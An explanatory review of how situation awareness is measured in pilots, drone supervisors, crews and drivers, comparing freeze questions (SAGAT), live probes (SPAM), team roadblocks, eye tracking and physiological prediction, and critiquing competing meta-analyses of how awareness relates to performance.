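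Strybel and colleagues tested the method on 13 pilots who flew simulated approaches to Dallas–Fort Worth airport while keeping a set distance behind another aircraft. In four of the eight flights, the pilots received a SPAM question by text message every two minutes. In the other four, the simulation stopped twice for a written SAGAT test of eight questions. The researchers assumed that pilots with good awareness would make fewer and smaller speed changes.

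Acceptance times rose modestly with the pilots' own workload ratings (r = 0.32). Slower answers were associated with more variable speed (r = 0.28), which accounts for about 8% of the variation, while the percentage of correct answers predicted nothing. This fits the idea that answer time is more informative than accuracy when the displays stay on.

Speed also varied more on the SPAM flights than on the SAGAT flights (p = 0.03). Strybel and colleagues took this as a sign that the questions interfered with flying. But the experiment had no flights without questions, so a helpful rest during the pauses in the SAGAT flights could also explain the difference.

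Questions can also steer attention. In *Reactivity Effects of Situational Awareness SPAM Questionnaires on Enroute ATC* (2026), psychology students with no air traffic control experience answered a call with three questions every two minutes. The calls affected how the students handled traffic at the time, and the effect depended on which level of awareness the questions addressed. Only students who had been answering questions about the future kept the same strategy in the next scenario. Experienced controllers have settled habits and may be harder to sway, but a researcher who asks about the future should expect some operators to start thinking about it more.

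### One pilot and ninety delivery drones

Live questions suit automated work in which the operator has little to do but must stay ready to act. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, used them with pilots from Wing, a delivery company whose drones take orders, fly and land by themselves. The supervising pilot's only decision in the simulation was whether to pause the system so that no more drones would take off. Adams and colleagues wanted to know whether pilots would perform worse with more drones in the air.

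Six pilots each supervised simulated drones over the Dallas–Fort Worth area for two hours. In the first hour, about 30 drones were in the air at a time. Three of the pilots had drones flying from 10 bases, and the other three from 24. In the second hour, later the same day, all six had 24 bases. The plan was to have 80 to 100 drones in the air at a time, but the simulator produced an average of about 90 in one week of testing and 62 in the next, and the researchers could not find out why.

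Each hour consisted of six ten-minute tasks in a fixed order. Three were uneventful. In the first of the others, one crewed aircraft came near the drones. In the second, two did, and in the third, the weather turned bad. The pilots were supposed to keep the system running when the aircraft appeared and to pause it for the weather.

Three questions came up in every task, which makes 18 an hour:

| Time into the task | Question | Answer scored as correct |
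|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Which aircraft in the outer ring is the most erratic? | The approaching crewed aircraft if there was one, otherwise any aircraft on the display |
| 4½ minutes | Do you expect to change the system status in the next three minutes? | "No", but in bad weather only if the pilot had already paused the system |
| 8 minutes | Do you expect the system's operability to change in the next two minutes? | The same |

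The pilots answered 92.6% of the questions correctly in the first hour, regardless of how many bases they had, and 96.3% in the second. Adams and colleagues conclude that awareness was very good throughout. They also write that their results as a whole, including workload estimates from body sensors, "debunk" the theory that more drones mean worse performance.

A score this close to the maximum rules out a large drop in accuracy from adding drones. If accuracy had fallen to 70%, the pilots would have given about 32 wrong answers in the second hour instead of 4. But it can't distinguish a pilot who knows the situation thoroughly from one who knows just enough to answer, or show whether a pilot has to search harder as the number of drones grows. SPAM uses answer times to detect these differences. Adams and colleagues recorded the times but judged awareness by accuracy alone.

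The questions were also easy to get right without knowing much. A pilot who named any aircraft on the screen, said "no" to everything else and never noticed the weather would get at least 14 of the 18 answers right, or 78%. None of the questions concerned an individual drone, so a pilot could answer all of them without knowing what the drones were doing. But this matches the job, because a Wing pilot watches for crewed aircraft and bad weather and leaves the deliveries to the machines.

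The mistakes are more informative than the average. The percentages and the researchers' account of the errors together give these counts of wrong answers:

| Task | First hour, about 30 drones | Second hour, about 76 drones |
|---|---|---|
| Three uneventful tasks | 0 of 54 | 0 of 54 |
| One crewed aircraft | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Two crewed aircraft | 1 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| Bad weather | 7 of 18 | 2 of 18 |

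In the first hour, the wind speed in the weather report rose from 12 to 22 knots. This was the only event of the hour that required the pilots to act. More than two minutes later, four of the six pilots had not paused the system, and after more than five minutes, three still had not. The overall score nevertheless stayed above 92%.

There are reasons not to judge the pilots harshly. They normally use live weather tools, but in the experiment they had a line of coded text on a slide in the corner of a screen. Adams and colleagues also say that the briefings before the session influenced the result. By the second hour the pilots knew what might happen, and most caught the change. But because the hour with more drones always came second, what the pilots had learned could have hidden any harm from the extra drones. A fairer test would give half the pilots the hour with more drones first.

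### Can an intention be wrong?

Most of the wrong answers in the Wing study were to a question about the pilot's own plans. During the first hour's bad weather, four pilots did not give the answer the researchers wanted when asked whether they expected to change the system's status in the next three minutes. Adams and colleagues marked "no" wrong if the pilot had not paused the system, explaining that such a pilot had failed to notice the weather or react to it.

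However, that "no" was probably a true report of what the pilot intended, because a pilot who has not seen the new weather report has no plan to pause. It could even be a correct forecast. Three of the four pilots had still not paused the system at the eight-minute question, so if they had said "no" at four and a half minutes, they were right about what they would do in the next three minutes.

The pilot's understanding of the weather was wrong, and so was the plan that relied on it. The reference answer was based on what a well-informed pilot would already have done. This is a reasonable standard for judging awareness or compliance with procedure, but not for judging whether people have described their own intentions accurately.

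The scoring rule also meant that in bad weather, only a pilot who had already paused and said "no" could be right. A pilot who had just read the report and was reaching for the pause button would truthfully say "yes" and be marked wrong. Two pilots could both say "no" and get different marks because only one had pressed the button. For these questions, the simulator's record of when each pilot paused contains nearly all the information in the score.

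Researchers run into trouble when they use one question to find out both what a pilot knows and what the pilot plans to do. They could first ask whether the wind is within the limits for flying and score the reply against the weather report, then ask whether the pilot plans to pause and record the reply without scoring it. Suppose the wind is too strong and two pilots both plan to carry on. One thinks the wind is acceptable and has missed a fact. The other knows it is too strong, but may not know the rule or may be weighing safety against deliveries differently from the company. Training on the weather display would help only the first pilot.

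One pilot's "maybe" also counted as an error. The pilot had noticed an approaching aircraft on the screen, and the drones were still flying. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the answer might be partly correct, but they had designed the event so that no pause would be necessary. The pilot could not have known that, so "maybe" may have been the most accurate way to state their intent.

### Putting a roadblock in front of a crew

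A researcher who questions only one operator misses a good deal about the crew, because the person who notices a problem is often not the one who can fix it. Researchers disagree about what it means for a team to be aware. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses Endsley's definition, by which a team is aware to the degree that every member has the awareness needed for their responsibilities. Under this definition, researchers can question each member separately and combine the scores.

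In *Measuring team situation awareness in decentralized command and control environments*, Gorman, Cooke and Winner asked whether every team member must be aware independently, or whether a team's awareness arises from the way its members interact. Their measure, Coordinated Awareness of Situation by Teams (CAST), is based on the second idea. Researchers put an unexpected obstacle, called a roadblock, into a simulated mission and watch how the crew responds, without asking the crew any questions.

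Researchers might add a target in mid-flight or cut a communication channel. They then record who notices, who tells whom, how the crew responds and whether it overcomes the obstacle. A crew has good awareness in this sense if it notices the change in time and corrects for it, involving only the members whose help is needed. For example, if only the navigator and pilot need to act on a new target, the crew gains nothing by having everyone discuss it.

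In *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016) used roadblocks to compare all-human crews with crews that included an artificial pilot. Each crew had up to 40 minutes to photograph 11 or 12 targets with a simulated drone. A navigator planned the route and told the pilot about each target. The pilot agreed on a height and speed with the photographer, who then reported whether the picture was good. The three communicated by text message, and none had all the information needed to do the job alone.

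Thirty crews flew five missions each. Ten crews had three novices. The rest had a novice navigator and photographer, with either an experimenter or a computer program as the pilot. The experimenter followed a script for asking for information and passing it on at the right time. The program was a model of human thinking with a vocabulary of 58,000 words, but it often misinterpreted free text, so the researchers gave its teammates message templates.

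Crews with the expert pilot overcame far more of their roadblocks than the other crews did. Their odds of success were about four times those of the all-novice crews and seven times those of the crews with the artificial pilot. If the all-novice crews had overcome half of their roadblocks, for example, the crews with the expert pilot would have overcome about 81% and the crews with the artificial pilot about 38%. The difference between the all-novice crews and those with the artificial pilot was not significant (p = 0.19).

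The crews' messages may explain this result. Expert-led crews sent an average of 25.5 general status updates, compared with 19.3 for novice crews and 14.9 for crews with the artificial pilot. The crews with the artificial pilot also repeated their requests most often. Cooke and colleagues describe this pattern as pulling information (asking for it) rather than pushing it (offering it before anyone asks). According to *Team Coordination of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2019), pushing matters when a roadblock appears because each member has to anticipate what the others will need.

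The people may have adapted to the machine. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) published a journal account of the comparison, *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*. According to Lematta (2019), in *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming*, they noted that the artificial pilot failed to anticipate its teammates' needs and that the human members seemed to respond by doing the same. Scoring each person separately would probably not reveal this.

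Part of the result has simpler explanations. The artificial pilot stopped communicating in four missions because of technical faults, and its teammates had to write in a restricted style. They may have noticed a roadblock but been unable to communicate it to the pilot. Roadblocks appeared when the drone reached certain points, so the expert-led crews met more of them. The final comparisons also appear to treat each roadblock as a separate case, although the same crew met several, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

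Lematta examined later crews, each with a human navigator, a human photographer and an artificial pilot, over ten missions. This time the roadblocks were failures of the automation and of the artificial pilot. Lematta counted messages that were new for that crew, either in content or in who sent them to whom. The best-performing crews sent more new messages than the middle-performing ones, and crews in general sent more in missions with an unfamiliar failure. This gives some support to the idea that crews cope with surprises by trying new ways of working together, although good crews may also have had more time to experiment.

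CAST can show where a response broke down, which a quiz can't. For example, a navigator may see the new target and forget to mention it, or may tell the photographer, who can't steer the drone. Crews that fail in these ways need practice in passing on information, and a better display would do little to help them. CAST also doesn't require pausing the task, so researchers can use it in live exercises if they can create the disturbance safely.

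A CAST score is much weaker evidence of what each person understood. A photographer who notices the problem but stays silent leaves the same record as one who never noticed it, so a researcher still has to ask which happened. A pilot can turn towards a new target because the navigator said so, without knowing why. A crew can also understand a roadblock fully but fail because someone flies badly, or get past it by luck. Because success depends on skill as well as awareness, CAST scores and mission performance may partly measure the same thing.

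## Freeze questions compared with eye movements: the Delft dial experiment

In 2019, a group led from Delft University of Technology argued that researchers could measure awareness better by tracking operators' eyes than by freezing a simulation to question them. The group set out six problems with freezing and reported an experiment in which 86 students watched moving dials. How often the students looked at the right dial at the right moment predicted their performance far better than their answers about the dials did.

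### Six objections to freezing

Operators need time to answer, and they may forget part of the situation before they finish. They may also remember what is familiar better than what matters. Endsley responds with her experiment on fighter pilots, whose errors did not grow even over five or six minutes. In a driving experiment, however, people forgot where other cars were in the about 14 seconds they took to report the positions. Both results may be right, because the pilots were experts recalling facts such as altitude and fuel, while the drivers had to recall the positions of several moving cars.

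A freeze may also change how people perform once the task resumes. Endsley found no significant effect in simulated air combat, but a 2004 driving experiment found that freezes worsened performance. This supports her advice to include some trials without freezes.

The Delft group doubts that answers on a form reflect the awareness a person had while absorbed in flying or driving, because the person has stopped the task to fill it in. No experiment is likely to settle this, because it is partly a disagreement about what awareness is. Endsley treats awareness as knowledge that a person can keep for a while after the task stops, whereas the Delft group describes a "grip" on the environment that a person has only while engaged with it.

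People also respond to things they can't report. An operator may react correctly to a gauge without being able to say what it showed. Endsley accepted in 1995 that people process some information automatically, but she considered this a small threat to SAGAT. She argued that operators can still retrieve such information from long-term memory, that multiple-choice questions make this easier, and that operators who expect questions will remember more. The last argument implies that SAGAT is somewhat intrusive, because expecting questions changes what operators remember.

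Freezes also happen only every few minutes, so a researcher learns nothing about a lapse that begins and ends between two of them, or about what caused it. Collecting 30 to 60 answers per question, as Endsley advises, makes the average more precise but doesn't reveal these lapses or their causes.

The remaining objection, which supporters of SPAM share, is that a blank screen penalises people for relying on their displays as the designers intended.

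### How a richer display can lower the score

The Delft group's evidence for this objection is a study of military planning. Battlegroup commanders usually tell their planning teams what they intend and then leave to do other work. In *How can we support the commander's involvement in the planning process?*, Walker, Stanton and colleagues (2009) examined whether technology could keep the commander involved from a distance. They gave 36 three-person teams a planning task based on chess and compared face-to-face planning with planning at a distance over several kinds of communication link.

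When team members were apart, they made more chess moves, felt more time pressure and did considerably better on a test of recall, but time taken and overall workload stayed about the same. According to the Delft group, recall also got worse as the communication link got richer, with voice-only teams scoring better than those with video or a data link.

The scores probably rose without screens for a reason that has little to do with good planning, so they are weak grounds for replacing the commander's screens with a telephone. People who can only talk must keep the whole board in their heads, so they remember it better when tested than people who can look at a screen to find the knight. Three of the study's authors later gave the same explanation, saying that the more the equipment supports people, the less they have to remember.

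The study is weaker evidence against SAGAT than it first appears. Walker and colleagues call their test "surprise recall", which suggests that the teams did not expect it, whereas under Endsley's instructions operators know that questions are coming and practise answering them. Scores on an unexpected test depend more on what people happened to memorise.

The objection also applies mainly to questions about facts that a display shows. A chess player who can see the board still has to work out which piece is in danger and what the opponent will do next. A designer comparing a voice link with a shared screen could reduce the problem by asking more level 2 and level 3 questions, or by using live probes, which leave the screen on.

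### Six dials and a space bar

The Delft experiment used a task that the engineer John Senders devised to study how people monitor instruments. Each student sat with their head in a support, facing a screen that showed six dials, while a camera tracked their eyes. Each dial had a moving pointer and a dashed line marking a threshold. The students had to press the space bar whenever a pointer crossed its threshold in either direction.

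The pointers moved at random, and the fastest varied 16 times as quickly as the slowest. Each student watched seven 90-second videos, each with 74 to 115 crossings, or roughly one per second. The students couldn't look at all six dials at once, so they had to keep choosing where to look.

The screen went blank after each video, and the students drew on paper where each pointer had been at that moment. They also named the last dial to cross its threshold and the next one they expected to respond to, and rated how sure they were.

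The researchers calculated three scores for each student:

- Performance was the percentage of crossings for which the student pressed the space bar within half a second, before or after.
- The eye score was the percentage of crossings for which the student looked at the dial in question within the same half-second limits.
- The freeze score was the percentage of the 42 pointers (six in each of seven videos) that the student drew on the correct side of the threshold. Someone who guessed would average 50%.

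When a student had looked at the dial, they pressed the bar for 60.8% of crossings, compared with 28.4% when they had not. The correlations with performance were as follows:

| Score | Compared across | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Eye score | Individual crossings | 0.31 |
| Eye score | Students | 0.78 |
| Freeze score | Students | 0.20 |

The freeze method has no figure for individual crossings because the students answered questions only after each video. The fair comparison is therefore between 0.78 and 0.20. With 86 students, a correlation of 0.20 is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard (p ≈ 0.06).

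The students generally answered poorly. The average freeze score was 57.7%, and the average confidence was about 4 on a scale from 1 to 10. They correctly named the last dial to cross its threshold 31% of the time and the next dial they would respond to 17% of the time. Guessing would give about 17% for each.

### Why the eye score did so well

The result partly reflects how much data went into each score. The eye score drew on more than 500 crossings per student, while the freeze score drew on 42 answers given at seven moments. If all the students had known equally much about the dials, luck alone would have given their freeze scores a standard deviation of about 7.6 percentage points. The actual figure was 8.6, which implies a reliability of only about 0.2, so most of the difference between students' freeze scores was noise. Correcting for that noise would raise the correlation with performance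 from 0.20 to about 0.4. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that a longer freeze test would have correlated considerably better with performance, though probably still not as well as the eye score.

A bigger problem is how closely the eye score matches the task. The students had to notice crossings, which nearly always required looking at the dial, and both scores used the same crossings and half-second limits. A student who looked at more dials as they crossed was therefore bound to detect more crossings. The correlation of 0.78 shows that students differed mainly in how well they directed their eyes. It doesn't show that eye movements measure awareness in work where people can easily look at the right thing but struggle to understand it.

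The Delft group makes the same criticism of other measures. It calls performance-based measures of awareness circular because they define awareness by the performance it is supposed to predict. It also discounts a correlation of 0.56 between SAGAT scores and a test of hazard anticipation in driving, because both require people to predict what will happen next. By that standard, a high correlation between looking at dials and detecting what they do should also be discounted.

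The group defends the eye score on the grounds that it doesn't require the operator to do anything, which is an advantage in supervisory work. But the experiment can't show how well the score carries over to that work, because it tested the score only against a task in which people pressed a key about every second or two.

The group also interprets the poor freeze scores as a sign that people could hardly remember what they had seen seconds earlier. But the students may never have known where all the pointers were when the screen went blank. A student who had last looked at a fast pointer two seconds before then could not tell where it had moved since. In that case, the low freeze scores accurately reflected that the students did not know the state of all six dials. They could still do the task reasonably well, since it required them to catch crossings as they happened, not to keep track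 of the whole panel.

The task also tested almost nothing beyond level 1. The pointers moved at random, stood for nothing and did not affect one another, so there was little to understand or predict. The researchers acknowledge that people would probably answer better in a meaningful task, such as running a power plant, where they could group related facts and concentrate on the important ones. They also say that eye scores still need to be tested in such tasks and compared with later performance, not just performance at the same moment.

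The experiment also did not test several of the six objections. Each video ended when the screen went blank, so the students had no interrupted task to resume. They knew when each set of questions would come, whereas SAGAT freezes should be unpredictable.

### What an eye tracker can't tell

Other studies support a connection between gaze and awareness in more realistic work. In one, air traffic controllers who spent more of their time looking at important aircraft performed better and scored higher on SAGAT. Linkov and Vanžura cite another in which eye fixations predicted SAGAT scores. But *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure*, a study of simulated emergency care, concludes that little research supports eye tracking as a measure of awareness. It also points out that eye trackers miss what people learn by listening. A drone pilot who hears about a storm over the radio may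 understand the drone's detour without looking at the weather display.

People can also look at something without noticing it. Even when the Delft students looked at a dial around the time of a crossing, they failed to press the bar in time for 39% of crossings. Some may have looked just after the pointer crossed, or pressed too late, but drivers are known to hit things they were looking straight at. *Physiological sensing for situational awareness*, a review, explains that eye tracking records where people point their eyes but largely misses shifts of attention without an eye movement.

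The opposite error is also possible, since the students sometimes got credit for crossings at dials they had not looked at. They may have seen the movement in their peripheral vision. But the space bar did not record which dial a student meant, and another pointer often crossed its threshold within the same second, so some of these presses were probably for a different dial.

Like a SAGAT question, an eye-movement score needs a reference answer. Suppose a parked sports car starts to edge into the road. A driver who glances at it is probably aware of the danger, while one who keeps glancing at an empty pavement is probably distracted, even if their eyes move just as much. To score them, a researcher or a computer must first identify the sports car as important. One way to identify what is important is to use a model of attention such as SEEV, which predicts where people will look from how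 conspicuous each item is, how far the eyes must travel to it, how often it changes and how much it matters to the task. Scoring eye movements therefore replaces the choice of questions with a choice of what counts as important, and an analyst can overlook the same things in either case.

Eye movements can fail to reveal a misunderstanding, as in the case of the drone pilot who misunderstands the auto-router. The pilot looks at the storm, the new route and the fuel gauge at the right moments and gets a perfect eye score, but wrongly believes that the drone will return to its old path. A colleague who knows that it won't could have the same eye movements. A single question about the next turn would show which of them misunderstands the auto-router.

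### Predicting answers from brain, eyes and heart

Researchers can collect many bodily signals and use a statistical model to find which ones are associated with good answers, instead of deciding in advance what a glance means. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) did this in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* with 31 people, most of whom were not pilots. (The second author is Tristan Endsley, not Mica.) In a NASA flight simulation, the participants watched warning lights and gauges, took over steering when the autopilot failed, changed radio frequencies when called and pumped fuel between tanks.

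Participants wore six sensors, which recorded the brain's electrical activity, blood oxygen at the front of the brain, eye movements and pupil size, heartbeat, breathing, and the skin's sweat response. The simulation lasted 24 minutes and froze 12 times. At each freeze, participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of awareness. A level 2 question might be whether the fuel in a tank was rising, and a level 3 question whether the tank would pass its limit within 30 seconds.

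The researchers adjusted the scores for the difficulty of the questions, averaged them over three successive freezes to reduce noise and used linear regression to predict the averages from the signals. They measured accuracy with Q², calculated on data that the model had not seen:

Q² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors ÷ sum of squared differences from the average score)

A Q² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model does no better than always predicting the average score. The researchers tried a single regression on all the signals and a combination of separate predictions from each sensor. They then repeated the second method with only the two most useful sensors.

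| Awareness score | Six sensors, single regression | Six sensors, combined predictions | Brain activity and eyes, combined predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Level 2 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Level 3 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Total | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

A Q² of 0.41 means that the typical error is about 23% smaller than if you predicted the average every time. Smith and colleagues conclude that the signals carry information about awareness but may not yet be good enough to use during operations. The figure of 0.48 is probably too favourable, because the researchers chose the two sensors after seeing how well each did on the same data.

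None of these figures measures how well the models would work on a new person. The researchers divided the data into five parts, built a model on four and tested it on the fifth, but every participant had data in all five. The model could therefore learn that someone with, say, unusually large pupils tended to score well, then recognise the same person in the test data and predict a high score. The researchers did test models on left-out participants when choosing which model to use, but the published accuracy comes from the five-part test.

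The averaging makes this problem worse. Two neighbouring averages share two of their three freezes, so they would correlate at about 0.67 even if every answer were a guess. Each participant contributed only about ten averages, spread over all five parts, so almost every score in the test data shared freezes with a score in the training data.

As a check, the researchers shuffled the scores among the trials 50 times and built new models, all of which did worse than the real ones. This rules out the method finding equally good patterns in noise. But shuffling also breaks the link between each person and their scores, so it can't show whether the real models relied partly on identifying the participant. A stricter test would build the model on 30 participants and predict the scores of the one left out. A model for an adaptive cockpit would need to pass this test, unless every new pilot first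 sat through a series of freezes to calibrate it.

Even a model that passed would only predict answers to freeze questions. It would save later operators from being interrupted, and with enough data it could average out the lucky guesses that make yes-or-no answers noisy. It could not correct a consistent fault in the answers it learned from, such as a topic the questions left out. If people with a good display remember less because they can look things up, as in the chess study, the model may learn to treat their reliance on the display as poor awareness. An automated assistant using that model could then take work away from operators who knew where to find the information they needed.

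## Do awareness scores mean better performance? Two meta-analyses

Designers and trainers usually measure situation awareness because they expect operators who understand more to perform better. Few experiments have enough participants to test this, so researchers have pooled results in meta-analyses. Endsley, who devised SAGAT, concluded from one meta-analysis that SAGAT is highly sensitive and predicts performance. A team at the US Army Research Laboratory concluded from another that awareness is only weakly related to performance on average, and that the strength of the relationship varies greatly. The two analyses disagree mainly because they treated statistically non-significant results differently.

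### What Endsley counted

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) covers 243 studies that used SAGAT, SPAM or a related probe. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) critiqued the article after it first appeared online in 2019. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, they found no clear rules for which papers Endsley included.

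Endsley assessed sensitivity by counting how often a technique detected an expected difference, such as one between experts and novices or between two displays. SAGAT did so in 85.5% of 152 studies. In 64 of these, researchers used it as she intended, with freezes during the task, enough participants and a separate analysis of each question or level of awareness. The rate in those studies was 94%, which implies about 80% in the other 88. SPAM, which leaves the displays on, detected the expected difference in 64% of studies, and other live probes did so in 73%.

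Endsley's summary compares SPAM's 64% with SAGAT's 94%, which is the rate when researchers use SAGAT well. The gap is smaller but still wide with SAGAT's overall rate of 85.5%.

Analysing each question separately also gives a study more chances of a significant result. If a new display made no difference, one test of a pooled score would have a 5% chance of a false positive, but tests of ten unrelated questions would have a 40% chance of at least one. According to Bakdash and colleagues, Endsley counted a study as a success if it had at least one significant result. Part of the rise from 80% to 94% may therefore come from extra tests rather than better technique. On the other hand, some studies may have found no effect with SAGAT because the display that was supposed to help did not.

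Endsley also found that the questions harmed performance or increased workload in 6 of 15 SPAM studies and none of 11 SAGAT studies. Chance would rarely produce a difference this large (p ≈ 0.02 by Fisher's exact test), but eleven studies are too few to show that freezes are harmless. If freezes caused detectable harm in one study in five, there would still be about a 9% chance of finding none in eleven studies. Small studies can also miss modest harm, as Endsley's experiments with fighter pilots might have done.

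Endsley assessed predictiveness using 46 papers that related awareness to performance. A paper scored 1 if it reported at least one significant positive correlation, 0.5 if its best result was only marginally significant (p between 0.05 and 0.10), and 0 otherwise. SAGAT and SPAM were equally predictive. To estimate the strength of the relationship, she averaged only the significant and marginal correlations, which gave 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM.

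Endsley left out the rest because not all awareness is relevant to every measure of performance, which is a reasonable concern. A drone pilot's knowledge of nearby air traffic may have nothing to do with how long the drone can stay over a road junction, so a correlation near zero would not mean the measure had failed. But Endsley used statistical significance to decide what was relevant, so a weak correlation could never count against SAGAT. It would be fairer to decide, before looking at the correlations, which questions should predict which results.

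### An average of 678 correlations

Bakdash and five colleagues (2021) systematically searched the literature and collected 678 correlations between awareness and performance from 77 papers, which used ten different measures of awareness. The average correlation was 0.26. An earlier version of the analysis, *The Validity of Situation Awareness for Performance* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020), covered half as many papers and had a similar average of 0.24.

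A correlation of 0.26 means that awareness and performance scores share about 7% of their variation (0.26 squared). The rest reflects other factors, including skill, equipment, luck and errors in measuring both awareness and performance. With this correlation, if you picked two drone pilots at random and bet that the one with the higher awareness score would fly the better mission, you would win about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

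The correlation also varies a great deal around the average. Bakdash and colleagues estimate that in any one case it could plausibly be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.60. You would win the bet about 70% of the time at the top of that range but only 45% of the time at the bottom, where operators with higher awareness scores would tend to do slightly worse. The air traffic instructors, for example, knew more about the present but left more control actions undone.

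A researcher planning a new study therefore can't assume that the average correlation applies to their task. If the range covers 95% of cases, the true correlation will be zero or negative in about one case in ten. A small study adds random error to this variation. With 24 participants, the observed correlation could easily fall anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.7, and it would be negative about one time in five. A study would need about 114 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.26.

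Yuan, Zhao and Jia (2026) also found a positive association between awareness and performance, which they describe as moderate. Their more recent meta-analysis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness*, combined 265 results from 87 studies.

### Why the verdicts differ

Bakdash and colleagues reanalyzed the papers on Endsley's list to see how much her method mattered. Of the 46 papers, 38 were usable and contained 241 correlations. Just over half of these were not significant. The average of all 241 was 0.29, compared with 0.46 for the averages that Endsley published. The choice of papers therefore explains little of the disagreement, and self-ratings don't explain it either, because Endsley's list was about probes.

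The typical paper on the list had 24 participants and reported three correlations. The table shows how likely such a paper is to contain at least one significant positive result, and so to get full marks for predictiveness. The calculation treats the correlations as independent.

| Correlations in the paper | If the true correlation is 0.29 | If the true correlation is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 5% |
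| 3 | 79% | 14% |
| 10 | 99% | 40% |

A paper with ten correlations is almost certain to get the full score, even though each correlation has less than a 50% chance of being significant. Endsley's score therefore depends heavily on how many correlations researchers reported. Counting can show that awareness is sometimes related to performance, but it gives little idea of how strongly.

Her average has a different problem. With 24 participants, a correlation must reach about 0.34 to be significant in a one-tailed test, or 0.27 to be marginal. If you discard everything lower, the average can't fall below 0.27, even if awareness is unrelated to performance. *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses* describes the same bias in research on medical treatments, where small studies that reach significance tend to exaggerate the benefit.

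Some of the statistically significant results were also doubtful. Ten of the 38 papers measured the same people repeatedly but analysed the measurements as if each came from a different person. One tested 10 participants but calculated significance as though it had tested 54, reporting a correlation of 0.32 with p < 0.02. With the correct sample size, p would be about 0.37.

Bakdash and colleagues also found 139 results in 14 papers that researchers had evidently tested but either left out or described only as "not significant". Endsley's count would have ignored these anyway in any paper with at least one significant result. But an average can't include correlations that papers don't report, and these are probably weaker than the published ones. If all 139 were zero, the average would fall from 0.29 to about 0.18. That assumption is too pessimistic, since a small study can find a fairly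 large correlation that isn't significant, but the calculation suggests that even the Army team's averages may be too high. The absence of whole studies that were never published would inflate both the count and the average.

### SAGAT's standing in 2026

In a January 2026 review of 14 earlier reviews, Moens and colleagues nevertheless call SAGAT the current gold standard, provided that researchers follow the published procedure. All the evidence they present for its validity comes from two reviews by Endsley. They acknowledge that this may raise concerns about independence, but note that her reviews cover more than 200 studies by many different researchers. This is a good answer to the worry that she ran the experiments herself, but it doesn't address how she selected and counted the results. Moens and colleagues cite the 2020 critique of her method, but not the meta-analysis of 678 correlations.

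The reviews found little evidence on whether SAGAT is reliable. In one, only two of five studies reported any, and that evidence was favourable but of low quality. Another review reported a study of nursing students in which Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.373 to 0.723. Alpha measures how consistently people who do well on some questions also do well on others, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. For live probes, Moens and colleagues found no evidence of reliability.

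SAGAT's questions deliberately cover different things, so a low alpha is not necessarily a fault. A pilot can know exactly how much fuel is left and know nothing about the weather. It would be more useful to know whether the same pilots get similar scores in two comparable missions.

The reviews also disagree about intrusion. Some report that freezes don't affect performance, while another calls SAGAT intrusive. A construction study found SPAM less intrusive than SAGAT, the opposite of what Endsley's count suggests. Moens and colleagues think the reviewers probably meant different things by "intrusive." Endsley looked for effects on performance and workload. Moens and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether SAGAT's questions also change awareness.

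Moens and colleagues recommend that researchers using SAGAT space the freezes three to six minutes apart and ask about 10 to 15 questions at each. They also recommend separate scores for each freeze and level of awareness, although these are less reliable than a total score. They ask researchers to publish their questions, since nobody can judge or repeat a SAGAT study without them.

### What does a weak correlation count against?

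Part of the weakness may lie in the measures. Random error in either score makes a correlation look smaller than it is, and the standard correction is:

true correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of awareness score × reliability of performance score)

If performance is measured perfectly and awareness scores are as reliable as those of the nursing students, correcting the average correlation of 0.26 for measurement error would raise it to 0.31 with the highest alpha and 0.43 with the lowest. Awareness would then account for 9% to 18% of the variation in performance. The same correction roughly doubled the correlation for freeze questions in the Delft experiment. Allowing for errors in measuring performance would raise these figures further, but one study of nursing students is a weak basis for correcting results from pilots and drivers.

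A correlation can also be low because it measures only how well a straight line fits the data. *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat* (Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues, 2021) reports a curved relationship between a team's awareness and its performance. A drone pilot who misses a storm, for example, may lose the aircraft, but one who knows about the storm may gain little from knowing its exact width. Correlations also shrink when everyone scores about the same. The Wing pilots answered more than 90% of their questions correctly, which left little variation in awareness to explain any differences in their performance.

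SAGAT can still be good at comparing displays, because averaging over many operators cancels out much of the random error in each person's score. High sensitivity is therefore compatible with a correlation of 0.26.

Bakdash and colleagues think the results count against the concept too, and suggest revising the major theories of situation awareness. Endsley's theory is hard to test because it holds only that good awareness makes good performance more likely. A correlation of 0.26 is consistent with that, but so is almost any positive correlation. In sports research, for instance, one review found that SAGAT scores did not significantly predict performance, and a suggested explanation was that physical ability matters so much in sport. This is plausible, but it was suggested after the result. In a stronger test, researchers would say in advance which tasks should show a close relationship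 between awareness and performance.

The evidence suggests that a large improvement in awareness would bring a much smaller improvement in performance. *Educational Interventions to Enhance Situation Awareness* (Walshe, Crowley and colleagues, 2019) found that simulation training improved health workers' awareness by 0.61 of a standard deviation. If the average correlation of 0.26 between awareness and performance applied to these workers, and were entirely due to awareness improving performance, their performance would improve by about 0.16 of a standard deviation (0.61 × 0.26). That would move an average worker from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The true gain could be smaller if able people tend to have both good awareness and good performance, or larger if random error hides a stronger relationship.

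Even a small gain may be worth having when failures are serious. If 5% of operators perform below a safe standard, improving the whole group's performance by 0.16 standard deviations would reduce that to about 3.6%. But a designer can't infer this benefit from awareness scores alone, since their correlation with performance may be close to zero in some tasks. The designer also has to measure whether operators make fewer dangerous mistakes.

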